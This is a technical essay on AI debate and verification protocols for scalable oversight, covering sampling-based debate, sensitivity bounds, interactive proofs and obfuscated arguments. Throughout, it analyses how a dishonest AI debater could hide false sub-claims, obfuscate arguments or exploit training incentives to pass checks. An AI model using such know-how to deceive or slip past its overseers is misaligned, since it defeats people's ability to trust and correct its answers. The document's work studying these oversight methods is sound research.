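| Majority of 99 | 99 true | 99/50, about 2.0 | 50.5% |
| All 99 must be true | 98 true, 1 false | 1 | 100% |

In the last row, Alice defends the answer no. Her case depends only on the one sub-claim she calls false, so Bob goes straight to it. A rule that requires every sub-claim to hold is therefore very fragile for defending a yes but very stable for defending a no.

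Bob's weights can be unequal. Suppose a drug deserves approval if its safety trial is sound and at least two of its three efficacy trials are, and Alice says all four are sound. The best weights are 1 for the safety trial and 1/2 for each efficacy trial, which add up to 2.5. Bob therefore checks the safety trial 40% of the time and each efficacy trial 20% of the time. Whether Alice lies about the safety trial or about two efficacy trials, he has a 40% chance of finding a lie. If he chose evenly among the four, he would find a lie about the safety trial only 25% of the time.

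Complexity theorists developed this measure to study how few checks are needed to verify a claimed answer. Proving a majority of 99 papers with certainty takes 50 checks. But if a claimed majority is false because of lies about 17 or more of 66 papers, checking three of the 66 at random finds a lie about 60% of the time. Aaronson's *Quantum Certificate Complexity* studied random checks of this kind, which always accept the correct input and reject any input with a different answer at least half the time. Kulkarni and Tal report that the number of checks needed equals the fractional block sensitivity up to a constant factor.

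### One run of the protocol

The aggregator, the number of rounds $d$ and a sensitivity limit $\rho$ are fixed in advance. Alice answers the main question, and then each round goes as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into $q$ sub-claims and answers every one. She loses immediately if the aggregator, applied to these answers, doesn't return the answer she is defending.
2. Bob solves the dual program for her answers. If the total weight is more than $\rho$, Alice loses.
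3. Otherwise, Bob picks sub-claim $i$ with probability $t_i/\sum_j t_j$, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.

After $d$ rounds, the judge queries the human-judgment oracle on the remaining claim, and Alice wins if the oracle agrees with her. With $\rho=4$ and a majority vote of 99 papers, she needs at least 66 papers supporting her to pass step 2, because 65 gives a sensitivity of $65/16$, or about 4.06.

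The protocol also needs a safeguard against irrelevant sub-claims. Otherwise Alice could list 99 papers on another topic and answer truthfully about each one. So the aggregator may accept a decomposition only if correct answers to the sub-claims would give the correct answer to the claim. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify this, and they let the aggregator reject decompositions that are valid but hard to verify. This is a substantial assumption for informal questions. In the example, someone has to confirm that the 99 papers are the relevant ones and that a majority of them would settle the claim.

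Bob's objections have to be checkable too, or he could end any debate by calling Alice's argument too sensitive. He can prove an objection by listing sensitive blocks whose weights add up to more than $\rho$. A list of at most $q$ blocks is always enough, and the judge can check that a block is sensitive by running the aggregator once.

The protocol handles obfuscated arguments without anyone having to find the flaw. An argument with ten parts that must all be true has a sensitivity of ten, so if the limit is four, Alice loses as soon as she presents it. In the factoring example, she could stay under the limit by splitting the range into at most four intervals at a time. But after three rounds, each interval would still cover about a sixty-fourth of a 600-digit range, which is too large to settle with one question. The drawback is that an honest Alice with ten true steps loses in the same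 way.

### Why Bob can expose any false claim

Theorem 4.2 states that if Alice's answer to the main question is wrong, she loses a run with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$, whatever her strategy.

To prove it, suppose she is defending a wrong answer at the start of a round and passes both checks. Let $z$ be her answers to the sub-claims, $g$ the correct answers, and $B$ the set of sub-claims on which they differ. The aggregator returns her wrong answer when applied to $z$, since otherwise she would have lost at step 1. It returns the right answer when applied to $g$, because it accepts only decompositions with that property. Reversing her answers in $B$ turns $z$ into $g$ and changes the verdict, so $B$ is a sensitive block. Hence

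$$\Pr[\text{Bob picks a sub-claim in } B]=\frac{\sum_{i\in B}t_i}{\sum_j t_j}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sum_j t_j}\;\ge\;\frac1\rho.$$

The first inequality holds because the dual weights sum to at least 1 on every sensitive block, and the second because the total weight passed Bob's check.

If Bob picks a sub-claim in $B$, Alice enters the next round defending another wrong answer. The chance that he does is at least $1/\rho$ in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds, so Alice can't push it below $1/\rho$ by adapting her decompositions to his earlier picks. Over $d$ rounds, the chance is therefore at least $\rho^{-d}$ that she either loses by failing a check or ends up defending a wrong answer that the oracle contradicts.

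Bob never needs to know which sub-claims are in $B$, and the proof doesn't limit Alice's computing power. It also covers an Alice who randomises, because the bound holds for every possible outcome of her random choices. The Alice who secretly multiplies primes, for example, makes three claims about their products, and only she knows which one is false. If all three claims must hold and the limit is at least 3, Bob picks each with equal probability, so he finds the false one a third of the time, however well she hides the primes.

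### How many runs it takes

With $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, a lying Alice loses each run with probability at least 1/64. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so a single loss can decide the match against Alice. A lying Alice's chance of getting through $k$ runs without a loss is at most $(63/64)^k$, which falls below 1% at 293 runs. Each run uses at most one human judgment. A full tree with 99 sub-claims per split has $99^3=970{,}299$ end points, so 293 runs use at most about one human judgment for every 3,300 end points.

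The saving depends on $\rho$ being well below $q$. If the limit had to be 50 to allow majorities of 50 out of 99, the match would need about 576,000 runs. For arguments in which all 99 sub-claims must hold, it would need about 4.5 million runs, more than the number of end points.

Reaching 99% takes about $4.6\,\rho^d$ runs in general. Li and colleagues use a number of runs proportional to $\rho^d\log n$ so that the chance of a mistake shrinks as the question's length $n$ grows. With $q=99$ and $\rho=4$, $\rho^d$ is roughly the number of end points raised to the power 0.3. This reduction is large but only polynomial, so the number of runs still becomes unmanageable if the tree is exponentially large.

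Doubly-efficient debate could settle the same question with one human answer, but Alice would have to write out the whole tree, which has about 940 billion end points at depth 6. The sampling protocol needs about 19,000 runs and as many human answers, but Alice answers at most 594 sub-claims per run, or about 11 million in total. Which protocol is cheaper depends on how much a human judgment costs compared with a model's answer.

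### Whether honesty is a dominant strategy

Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is correct for Alice when her claim is true and she has a stable argument for it, because she then wins every run.

The description doesn't fit Bob in a single run. The three-step game is one round of this protocol, with a limit of 3 and an aggregator that requires all three steps to be true. The dual weights are all 1, so honest Bob checks a step at random. A Bob who knew which step Alice lied about would do better.

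Honest Bob has the best possible guarantee for a round in which he can't tell which answers are false. Whatever probabilities he chooses, some sensitive block has a total probability of at most $1/\mathrm{fbs}$. Suppose we draw a block at random in proportion to the best weights $w_B$. Each sub-claim is in the drawn block with probability at most $1/\mathrm{fbs}$, so the chance that Bob's pick lands in the drawn block, averaged over the draw, is also at most $1/\mathrm{fbs}$. At least one block must be at or below this average, and Alice can put her lies there. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham call this value, $1/\mathrm{fbs}$, a player's safety level in *Maxmin Strategies*, and the dual weights are a security strategy that reaches it. Aaronson had used this game, with Alice searching and Bob hiding, to study how many queries a quantum verifier needs.

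Repeating the game brings Bob close to dominance. Over 293 runs, he beats any Alice who makes a false claim at least 99% of the time, so no other Bob can do more than one percentage point better against her. This margin shrinks with more runs.

Even then, his strategy isn't close to dominant against an Alice whose main answer is right but who misstates something harmless. Suppose she correctly says that 66 of 99 papers support her, but wrongly says that a 67th doesn't. The dual weights on the papers she counts as unsupportive are zero, so honest Bob never picks that paper. A Bob who knew about her mistake could pick it and might win the run. This matters little for supervision, because the judge still gets the right answer to the main question.

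It matters more whether training rewards Bob for winning a run or a match. If the reward is per run, a Bob who learns where the current Alice usually hides her lies can win up to 64 times as often as honest Bob. Training would then draw him away from the dual weights, and Alice could respond by moving her lies. Developers can avoid this by fixing Bob's sampling rule, since he doesn't need to learn anything.

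### Are dominant strategies easier to train?

Li and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that dominant strategies are easier to train than Stackelberg equilibria. This is plausible for Alice. In a Stackelberg game, her rewards push her toward the right strategy only if Bob has already learned to respond well to her. If honesty is a dominant strategy, it is at least as good as lying against whichever Bob she currently faces.

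But "at least as good" allows ties. In the three-step game, if an untrained Bob always checks step 1, an honest Alice wins every time, and so does a liar whose false step is step 2. The liar then has no incentive to change. Even against honest Bob in the larger example, a liar may win 98.4% of single runs, compared with 100% for an honest Alice, so training has to detect a difference of 1.6 percentage points. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that the existence of a winning strategy doesn't ensure that a learner can find it.

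### What an honest Alice still has to do

The completeness theorem, Theorem 4.1, guarantees that an honest Alice always wins if the question has a decomposition tree in which she can find the sub-claims at every split, she can answer every claim, and the sensitivity at the correct answers is at most $\rho$ at every split. One such tree is enough, even if most ways of arguing for the answer are fragile.

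If splitting a claim takes time $T_D$ and answering one takes time $T$, each run takes her $O(d(T_D+qT))$ time. With $q = 99$ sub-claims per split and $d = 3$ rounds, she makes three splits and gives 297 answers. She doesn't have to write out the rest of the tree, but she must be able to answer whatever Bob might pick.

The requirement that Alice be able to answer the sub-claims is a real restriction. In the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement of prover–estimator debate, Irving explained that stability would be too easy to get without it, because anyone could rewrite a problem in terms of polynomials over finite fields, which would always supply plenty of independent evidence. But Alice might have no way to evaluate that evidence.

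Honesty can also be a losing strategy when no stable argument exists. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support Alice's claim, so the claim is true. If she reports 50, she fails the sensitivity check and loses every run. If she reports 66 instead, she passes the check, but 16 of those answers are lies. Bob has a 24% chance of picking one of the 16, and then has to find a hidden lie in each of the two remaining rounds, with about a 26% chance each time. If Alice has stable arguments for the papers that really support her, she loses only about 1.6% of runs.

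If Alice's reward depends on single runs, training would therefore favour exaggerating a close result over reporting it honestly. Rewarding her only for winning all 293 runs removes almost all of this incentive, because exaggeration would fail about 99% of the time. But the honest report would still fail every time, so the protocol can't reward her for an accurate answer here.

Long matches also penalize an Alice who makes occasional mistakes. Suppose the oracle disagrees with her final answer in one run out of a hundred, because either she or a human rater made an error. If these errors are independent, she loses at least one of 293 runs about 95% of the time. The judge could allow a few losses, but that works only if honest mistakes are clearly rarer than one run in 64, the minimum rate at which a liar loses. The tolerable rate of honest mistakes shrinks with $\rho^{-d}$ at greater depths,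 so large trees require very reliable judgments at the bottom.

### How the protocol does on the five tests

The guarantee holds for both debaters against opponents that are not restricted to a bounded set, whereas prover–estimator debate guaranteed this only for Alice. Honest Alice wins against every Bob, and honest Bob's bound holds even if Alice has unlimited computing power, so a developer who trains a much stronger Alice doesn't need to find a new Bob.

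Bob's strategy is efficient if he can solve the dual program efficiently. For a majority vote, the symmetry between papers gives the solution immediately. For an arbitrary aggregator, the program has a constraint for every sensitive block, and there can be almost $2^q$ blocks, so either $q$ has to be small or the aggregator needs structure that makes the program easy to solve. Alice's strategy is efficient if she can easily find and answer the sub-claims, which the theorem assumes.

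Bob's strategy can also be written down in full: he solves the dual program and draws a sub-claim. Alice's instructions are less complete because, although "answer truthfully" is clear enough, nobody has a general recipe for finding a stable decomposition.

On the fourth test, the protocol does better than prover–estimator debate because Bob's chance of success depends only on his own random choices, not on which question comes up. If Alice lies only about code security, she faces the same $\rho^{-d}$ bound on those questions as on any others. When a claim is false, the bound holds even if the honest side has no stable argument.

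The fifth test asks whether every equilibrium is honest. Suppose that Alice has a stable argument for the right answer to every question, and that neither player could raise its chance of winning by more than $\alpha$. Alice could win every run by being honest, so she must already be winning at least $1-\alpha$ of them, which leaves Bob with at most $\alpha$. If she gives wrong answers to a fraction $f$ of questions, Bob could win at least $f\rho^{-d}$ of the runs by switching to the dual weights. Therefore

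$$f\le 2\alpha\rho^d.$$

In an exact equilibrium, $\alpha$ is zero, so Alice answers every question correctly. This result covers Nash equilibria with randomised strategies, unlike the theorem for prover–estimator debate.

In approximate equilibria, the single-run bound on how often Alice is wrong is weak. With $\rho^d=64$ and $\alpha=0.001$, she could be wrong on up to 12.8% of questions. If the players instead compete over matches of 293 runs, Bob can win at least 99% of the matches in which she lies, and the bound for the same $\alpha$ falls to about 0.2%.

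## Guarantees that need no opponent

In the sampling protocol of Li and colleagues, the honest Bob only solves a linear program and draws a random number, so a second model may not be needed to check an answer. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) argue in *How to Avoid Debate* that it often isn't. They object that debate relies on two models with the right incentives and equal abilities, one of which tells the truth. In their alternative, a single model proves its answer to a verifier, whose rules ensure that false proofs fail.

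The objection about equal abilities applies to prover–estimator debate, which needs a Bob who can keep up with Alice. It doesn't apply to doubly-efficient debate, where an honest Bob beats an Alice with unlimited computing power, provided he can run the procedure $M$ himself. The objection about truthfulness applies to both protocols, because their soundness theorems describe what a particular Bob would achieve, and a trained Bob who plays differently may let false claims through.

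### One prover and a black box

In a single-prover interactive proof, soundness means that the verifier accepts a false claim with at most a small probability $\delta$, whatever the prover does. This bound comes from the verifier's rules, so it holds however developers trained the prover. Poor training can leave the prover unable to prove true claims, but it can't raise the chance that the verifier accepts a false one above $\delta$.

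When no step needs a black box, such proofs are very powerful. By Shamir's 1992 theorem IP = PSPACE, one untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any PSPACE problem. The proof turns logic into algebra by replacing "$x$ and $y$" with $xy$, and "$x$ or $y$" with $1-(1-x)(1-y)$. These formulas give the usual answers when $x$ and $y$ are 0 or 1, but they also accept other numbers, and the verifier tests the prover's claims at random ones. Two different polynomials of degree 100 agree at no more than 100 points, so a verifier that picks one of a billion points at random has at most a one in ten million chance of missing a difference.

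This fails when the computation has to ask a person. A lawyer can judge clause 3 of a contract, whose number in binary has the digits 1 and 1, but the verifier might need the lawyer's opinion of a clause with the digits 17 and 52, which doesn't exist. Complexity theorists say a result relativises if it stays true when every party can consult the same black box. Unlike IP = PSPACE, the 2018 debate theorem relativises, because its judge only needs to ask the black box ordinary questions.

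### Why the verifier can't skip questions

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that a cleverer encoding would not solve the problem in general. ROM stands for random oracle model, in which the black box gives a random answer to each new question and repeats it whenever the question recurs. For every time limit $t$, they found a problem that a computer with access to the oracle can solve in about $t$ steps, but no prover can help a verifier settle it with far fewer than $t$ oracle questions. This holds even with more rounds of interaction, and even if cheating provers have limited computing power. The proof builds on earlier work, including a 1994 proof that IP and PSPACE differ for almost every random oracle.

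Suppose a procedure approves a contract only if a lawyer approves all 2,000 clauses. One lawyer approves every clause, and another rejects a single clause, chosen at random. With the second lawyer, a cheating prover can run the honest prover's program and change the one rejection to an approval. It then sends exactly the messages that an honest prover would send with the first lawyer. A verifier that asks the lawyer about 50 clauses misses the rejected one 97.5% of the time, and then it cannot tell which lawyer it has.

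Human judgments aren't random, so a protocol might exploit known patterns in them. But the contract argument applies to any protocol that treats the lawyer as a black box.

### Robust computations

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result in two special cases. In the first, the computation is $\varepsilon$-robust, meaning its output stays the same when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. If a changed answer leads the computation to ask different questions later, only the original change counts toward that fraction. The condition must hold for every input, so a majority vote qualifies only if no input produces a close vote.

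Suppose a prover claims that most of 10,000 studies support a treatment, and the margin is always wide enough that changing 1,000 verdicts can't reverse the result. Then $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. To defend a false claim, the prover must misreport more than 1,000 verdicts, and 20 random checks would miss all of them at most 12% of the time.

Random checks work only if the prover has to stick to one list of answers, and the list may be too long for the verifier to read. The protocol deals with this as follows:

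1. The prover sorts the oracle questions into levels, so that each question depends only on answers at earlier levels. It sends a checksum of the questions and answers at each level.
2. The prover and verifier run an interactive proof of proximity. This kind of proof shows that a long list is close to an acceptable one, although the verifier reads only a few entries. An acceptable list here is one that makes the computation return yes and matches the checksums.
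3. The prover supplies the entries the verifier asks for, and the verifier spot-checks them by putting each question to the oracle.
4. The verifier also has to know that these were the right questions to ask. Since they depend on earlier answers, the two parties run another proof of proximity for the levels below, with new spot checks, and continue down to the first level.
5. Questions at the first level depend only on the input, so the prover can show that they are correct with an ordinary interactive proof that needs no oracle.

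The checksums make the recursion safe by stopping the prover from switching between nearby lists after seeing which entries the verifier needs. A proof of proximity alone would allow this, because it shows only that some nearby list would be acceptable. The checksums rule it out because any two different lists that are close to the same list have different checksums.

The complexities below omit constant and logarithmic factors and the length of each oracle query. The whole computation makes $\ell$ oracle queries in $a$ levels, its longest chain of operations has length $D$, and the input has length $n$. In the first two rows, a false claim passes with probability at most $2^{-\sigma}$.

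| Setting | Soundness | Oracle questions the verifier asks | Verifier's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, one level | Statistical | $\sigma/\varepsilon$ | $\sigma(\varepsilon\ell D+1/\varepsilon+n)$ | $D$ |
| Robust, several levels | Statistical | $\sigma a/\varepsilon$ | $\sigma a(\varepsilon\ell D+1/\varepsilon+n)$ | $aD$ |
| Robust, with cryptography | Computational | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon+n$ | Constant |
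| Low-degree oracle | Computational | 1 | $n$ | About $\log n$ |

For a fixed $\varepsilon$ and number of levels, human work doesn't grow with the length of the computation. The verifier's computing time does grow in the first two rows, through the term $\varepsilon\ell D$. The verifier can reduce that term by choosing a smaller $\varepsilon$ and asking people more questions, because a computation that is robust for one $\varepsilon$ is also robust for any smaller one. With a million oracle questions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\varepsilon\ell$ is 100,000 and $1/\varepsilon$ is 10. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, both are 1,000.

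### Statistical and computational soundness

Statistical soundness holds against provers with unlimited computing power. Computational soundness holds only against provers that run in polynomial time, and it depends on a cryptographic assumption.

In the cryptographic protocol for robust computations, the prover first compresses its list of questions and answers into a short fingerprint. It then proves that it knows a list with this fingerprint on which the computation returns yes. Finally, the verifier has the prover reveal $2/\varepsilon$ random entries and checks them with the oracle. A prover that could find two lists with the same fingerprint could swap entries after learning which ones the verifier had picked, so the guarantee covers only polynomial-time provers, which are assumed to be unable to find such lists. This is still much broader than a guarantee that requires Alice and Bob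 to be similar models, because a polynomial-time prover may be far more capable than anything else the developers have.

The theorem for this protocol guarantees that a false claim passes with probability at most 1/2. Seven runs in a row bring that probability below 1% and require 140 human judgments in the example with 10,000 studies.

Those judgments have to be reliable. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier that performs every check exactly, while a human reviewer may make mistakes. As in debate, such mistakes can make an honest prover fail. With independent errors in 1% of answers, it passes all 140 checks only about a quarter of the time. The published protocol doesn't allow any mismatches, though a verifier could allow a few, since a successful lie needs more than 10% of the entries to be wrong.

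### Low-degree oracles

In the other special case, the computation can be fragile, but the oracle's answers must be values of a polynomial of limited degree. The algebraic method then works again, because the verifier can query the oracle at points that don't correspond to any ordinary question.

The prover commits to a polynomial $G$ that lists its questions and a polynomial $F$ that lists the answers, and proves that the computation returns yes when given those answers. The verifier picks a random point $u$ and asks the oracle whether $F(u)$ is the right answer to $G(u)$. If any listed answer is wrong, $F$ differs from the correct polynomial almost everywhere, so this one question almost certainly reveals the error. Barbara and colleagues explain that their result doesn't rule out this protocol because their proof needs two oracles that differ in very few answers, and different low-degree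 polynomials are never that similar.

This case suits databases better than people, since there is no reason to think human judgments follow a low-degree polynomial. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but computing the extension at a random point generally uses every entry, so the verifier needs a trusted party to do it.

### A sampling Bob without a second model

The sampling protocol also spot-checks a robust argument. Its honest Bob follows a fixed rule, so he could be an ordinary program, and developers could run the protocol with one trained model. Li and colleagues don't propose this, but their proof doesn't require Bob to be a trained model. The program would have to keep its random choice secret until Alice had answered every sub-claim in the round. A lying Alice would then still lose each run with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. In this form, the protocol is a single-prover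 interactive proof with statistical soundness, and Chen and colleagues' objections to debate no longer apply.

The two conditions on arguments are related as well. If a computation with $\ell$ oracle answers is $\varepsilon$-robust, every set of changes that flips its result contains more than $\varepsilon\ell$ answers. Giving each answer a weight of $1/(\varepsilon\ell)$ therefore puts a weight of more than 1 on every such set, and the total weight is

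$$\ell\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon\ell}=\frac1\varepsilon.$$

So the fractional block sensitivity is at most $1/\varepsilon$. When 66 of 99 papers support a claim, 16 changes can't flip the majority, so the bound is $99/16$, or about 6.2. The true value is about 3.9, because Bob can ignore the 33 papers that Alice doesn't count.

Low sensitivity does not imply robustness, however. Suppose a drug deserves approval if its one safety trial and most of its 999 efficacy trials are sound, and Alice says that all 1,000 are. The sensitivity is about 3, and Bob checks the safety trial a third of the time. But changing one answer out of 1,000 can flip the result, so $\varepsilon$ has to be below 0.001, and the protocol for robust computations would need more than 1,000 checks.

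Each framework covers cases the other doesn't. Chen and colleagues' verifier needs a description of the entire computation at the start, whereas Alice, in Li and colleagues' framework, can come up with her sub-claims as the debate goes on. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify tasks that nobody knows how to describe in this way. But their protocol works for any sufficiently robust computation, while Li and colleagues need a tree of claims that all use one agreed aggregator and have low sensitivity at every split.

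The frameworks also fail differently when an argument is fragile. In the sampling protocol, Bob measures its sensitivity and rejects the argument, so an honest Alice may lose but a liar gains nothing. Chen and colleagues' protocol never tests robustness, so if the verifier overestimates it, a prover can hide a decisive lie among answers that the verifier is unlikely to check.

Robustness can also be hard to create. Chen and colleagues suggest redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered mistakes but not against a liar who concentrates on one question. In the contract example, suppose 101 lawyers judge each of the 2,000 clauses, and all of them approve. Changing 51 of the 202,000 answers is enough to reject one clause, and therefore the contract, so $\varepsilon$ is about 1/4,000. The verifier would need thousands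 of checks, more than if it asked one lawyer about every clause. Using more lawyers doesn't help, because the number of answers grows as fast as the number of changes needed.

### Training a model to prove its answers

If a fixed verifier guarantees soundness, training only has to teach the model to answer correctly and prove its answers. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) uses a hand-written verifier that accepts a wrong answer to any question with probability at most $s$, whatever model is trying to convince it. A model is $\beta$-self-proving if, on questions drawn from a given distribution, it convinces the verifier of its answer with probability at least $\beta$.

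Such a model must answer at least a fraction $\beta-s$ of the questions correctly, which is 94% when $\beta=0.95$ and $s=0.01$. The verifier would also catch a wrong answer to any given question at least 99% of the time, whereas an ordinary accuracy score of 94% would leave users unsure about any particular answer. Soundness holds in the worst case, and only the model's ability to prove its answers is measured on average and depends on training.

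Amit and colleagues analyse two ways to train the model. One has it imitate records of successful proofs, which someone must supply. The other lets it interact with the verifier and rewards it when the verifier accepts. They tested both on a simple arithmetic task. If Alice debated a fixed sampling program, she could learn in the second way.

Perfect completeness guarantees success only for a perfectly honest prover. A nearly honest one may fail often, and evaluations can separately measure how often it fails. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) includes six families of tasks whose verifiers accept a false claim less than once in eight million attempts. A language-model agent that passes such a test is very unlikely to have done so by luck.

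### What a second model can still do

Supporters of debate can reply that a capable Bob finds flaws that random checks miss. In the contract debate, he points to the rejected clause and the judge needs only one human answer, whereas a verifier without Bob would have to ask about most of the 2,000 clauses. Barbara and colleagues' result makes this a strong reply, because no better rules for a single prover and a black box can close that gap in general. The reply applies only when Bob can find the flaw, so it doesn't help with obfuscated arguments.

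A second model can also detect omissions. If Alice lists 99 papers but leaves out the 20 best studies, a sampling program can pick only from her list. The protocol depends on people being able to tell whether the list is a fair basis for the claim. Bob could name the missing studies if he knew the literature and the rules allowed it.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats counterarguments as part of the procedure that people would ideally follow, rather than part of the protocol that checks the result. A single prover could prove that it had followed such a procedure. But the procedure works well only if the counterarguments in it are good, and a model rewarded for defending its own answer has little reason to look for the best ones.

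Developers could combine the two approaches by using the sampling program first and then letting a trained Bob choose the sub-claims in some additional runs. These runs would not hurt an honest Alice with a stable argument, because she beats every Bob. A lying Alice would face a second opponent, who might know which sub-claims are flawed.

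## Whether stability is necessary, and how many arguments have it

Most of the guarantees so far require either that Alice writes out her whole argument, as in doubly-efficient debate, or that her argument still holds when its parts contain small errors, as in prover–estimator debate and the sampling protocol. Li and colleagues proved that the second condition is hard to avoid as long as human judgment remains a black box. Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments with Christiano in 2020, doubts that enough real arguments meet this condition.

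### How many questions a checker has to ask

The lower bound in Li and colleagues' paper holds even if the judge and an honest Bob act as a single checker. This checker sees the whole tree of sub-claims from the start, can talk to Alice without limit, and can choose each question to the human-judgment oracle based on earlier answers. Its only limit is $m$, the number of questions it can ask the oracle.

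Suppose the tree has $d$ levels and every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least $\rho$ under some set of human judgments. Theorem 5.1 states that for every such checker, there is a second set of judgments that reverses the main claim and yet satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[\text{checker accepts under the first set}]-\Pr[\text{checker accepts under the second}]\big|\le \min\{1,\;m\rho^{-d}\}.$$

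A tree with nine end points shows why. The main claim is a majority vote among three sub-claims, each sub-claim is a majority vote among three human answers, and all nine answers are yes. Each vote has a sensitivity of 1.5. Suppose the checker asks one question, chosen with any probabilities. Some pair of sub-claims has at most 2/3 of the total probability. Within each of those two sub-claims, some pair of answers has at most 2/3 of that sub-claim's probability. The checker therefore asks about one of these four answers with probability at most 4/9, which is $1/1.5^2$.

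Reversing those four answers makes both sub-claims and the main claim false. If Alice sends the same messages as before, the checker can detect the reversal only by asking about one of the four, so its chance of accepting changes by at most 4/9.

The general proof works the same way. The probabilities that the checker asks about each end point add up to at most $m$. The weights that define fractional block sensitivity then guarantee that some set of end points decides the main claim even though its probabilities add up to at most $m/\rho^d$. Li and colleagues note that the $\rho^d$ growth also follows from earlier work by Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan on how sensitivity multiplies when functions are nested.

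A checker that is right with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ in both cases therefore needs at least $(1-2\varepsilon)\rho^d$ questions. With $\rho=4$, $d=3$ and 99% reliability, that is 63 questions. The sampling protocol needs up to 293, so in this example no protocol could improve on it by more than a factor of about five. The two bounds are this close only when all the splits are about equally sensitive, because the lower bound depends on the least sensitive split in the tree and the protocol's guarantee depends on the most sensitive.

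The bound also shows that debate saves work only if the sensitivity $\rho$ is much smaller than the number of sub-claims in each split, so a low $\rho$ alone isn't enough. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps that must all be true, and it is split in half ten times. Each split has a sensitivity of only 2, lower than the 3.9 for a vote in which 66 of 99 papers agree. But $2^{10}$ is 1,024, so checking the argument takes about as many questions as it has steps. Two levels of the 99-paper vote have 9,801 end points, but $\rho^d$ is only about 15.

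Barnes and Christiano had concluded from their experiments that people can trust only arguments that are small or robust. The bound proves this within the black-box model.

### What the bound does not cover

The bound counts Bob's questions together with the judge's, so it doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge needs only one human answer. There, Bob finds the faulty step by predicting the human answer at every step, and each prediction counts as a question to the oracle. Stability is therefore necessary for keeping the total number of questions low, but not for keeping human work low. A large number of predictions may be acceptable if a model can make them with little compute.

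The bound also assumes that each end point is a different question. If a claim needs ten sub-claims that all depend on the same question, its sensitivity appears to be ten, but one answer settles it. Partial overlap also lowers sensitivity. Suppose 99 papers support a claim, and each holds up only if its own analysis is right and its dataset is sound. If every paper has its own dataset, the sensitivities of the two levels multiply to about 4. If all 99 share one dataset, the sensitivity of the whole tree is about 3, because a single question about the dataset covers every paper.

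The proof also treats human judgment as a black box, so it can reverse any set of human answers and leave the rest unchanged. But real judgments are connected. Someone who rejects one clause of a contract will probably reject another with the same wording. A protocol that used such connections could rule out some of the reversals. Li and colleagues cite IP = PSPACE as a sign of how much a protocol can gain from looking inside a computation. They think it implausible that anyone could do the same for human judgment, which would mean more or less reading its code, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption about people's answers would help.

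Finally, the bound applies when Alice can use any strategy. In the proof, she defends a false claim exactly as she would defend a true one, however much computation that takes. A real Alice has limited computation, and Li and colleagues suggest that Bob might exploit her limits if he can solve the same problems she can. Prover–estimator debate already relies on these limits, since Bob's estimates only have to be good enough that Alice can't beat them. But an honest Alice still needs stability in that protocol, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a different protocol could do without it.

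### Barnes's objection

The disagreement about frequency appeared in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 announcement. Barnes called the formalisation a big accomplishment but did not think it should much change views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. Barnes also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading.

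Jacob Pfau asked why the result shouldn't change people's views, since it leaves obfuscation as a problem only for completeness. Barnes replied that completeness had always been the problem, because a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to recognise honest arguments that look just like obfuscated ones, and Barnes did not think the new protocol did this for their original examples.

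This objection is fair, and the later sampling protocol doesn't answer it either. Bob's sensitivity check is a precise version of ignoring suspicious arguments, and it stops both liars and honest debaters from using fragile ones. Li and colleagues defend this as a natural restriction, because people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy judgments at every step and fails if one of them is wrong. That is a good reason to distrust such an argument, but a true claim may have no better argument to support it.

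When another commenter, Thomas Kwa, asked which claims might lack a stable argument, Barnes pointed to conjunctive arguments, including any proof in which every step has to be right. Barnes was reading the 2025 definition, which didn't allow errors to grow from the sub-claims to the main claim. The corrected definition does allow conjunctions, with a sensitivity equal to the number of parts, but the example with 1,024 steps shows that debate then saves nothing. Barnes also said that stability and compactness trade off, and that what matters is how quickly exploring the tree reveals which debater is dishonest. The quantity $\rho^{-d}$ measures this rate.

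Another example from the discussion is the claim that the largest person in the world is a man. One way to argue for it is to estimate how often a randomly chosen man is larger than a randomly chosen woman. If sizes follow bell curves with the same spread and there are four billion people of each sex, raising that estimate from 45% to 55% raises the chance that the largest person is a man from about 24% to about 76%. Near 50%, a small change in the estimate can therefore reverse the conclusion, much as a different result in one paper can when 50 of 99 agree. Arguing from a list of the largest people ever measured would avoid this comparison. Instability is a property of an argument, so Alice is unable to establish a claim only if every argument she can defend for it is unstable.

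### How common stable arguments might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability to hold with a small $\rho$ wherever people settle questions by weighing many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science and law. Their example is a drug supported by two thirds of the published studies. Other questions are conjunctive. For example, a program is secure only if it has no exploitable bug, and a contract is acceptable only if every clause is acceptable.

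The honest arguments from the 2020 experiments give some idea of what happens when people try to justify an expert's answer to a layperson. In the partial trees that Barnes and Christiano published for two physics questions, the largest disagreement at any end point was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, too small a difference for judges to resolve reliably. In another tree, about icebergs, only one branch had reached an end point after more than 20 statements.

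Barnes and Christiano had a general reason to expect this. Experts are often justifiably 90% confident of an answer, but they can much less often write out an argument that supports this confidence in steps a layperson can check. Their concepts make the reasoning short, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience that no argument captures.

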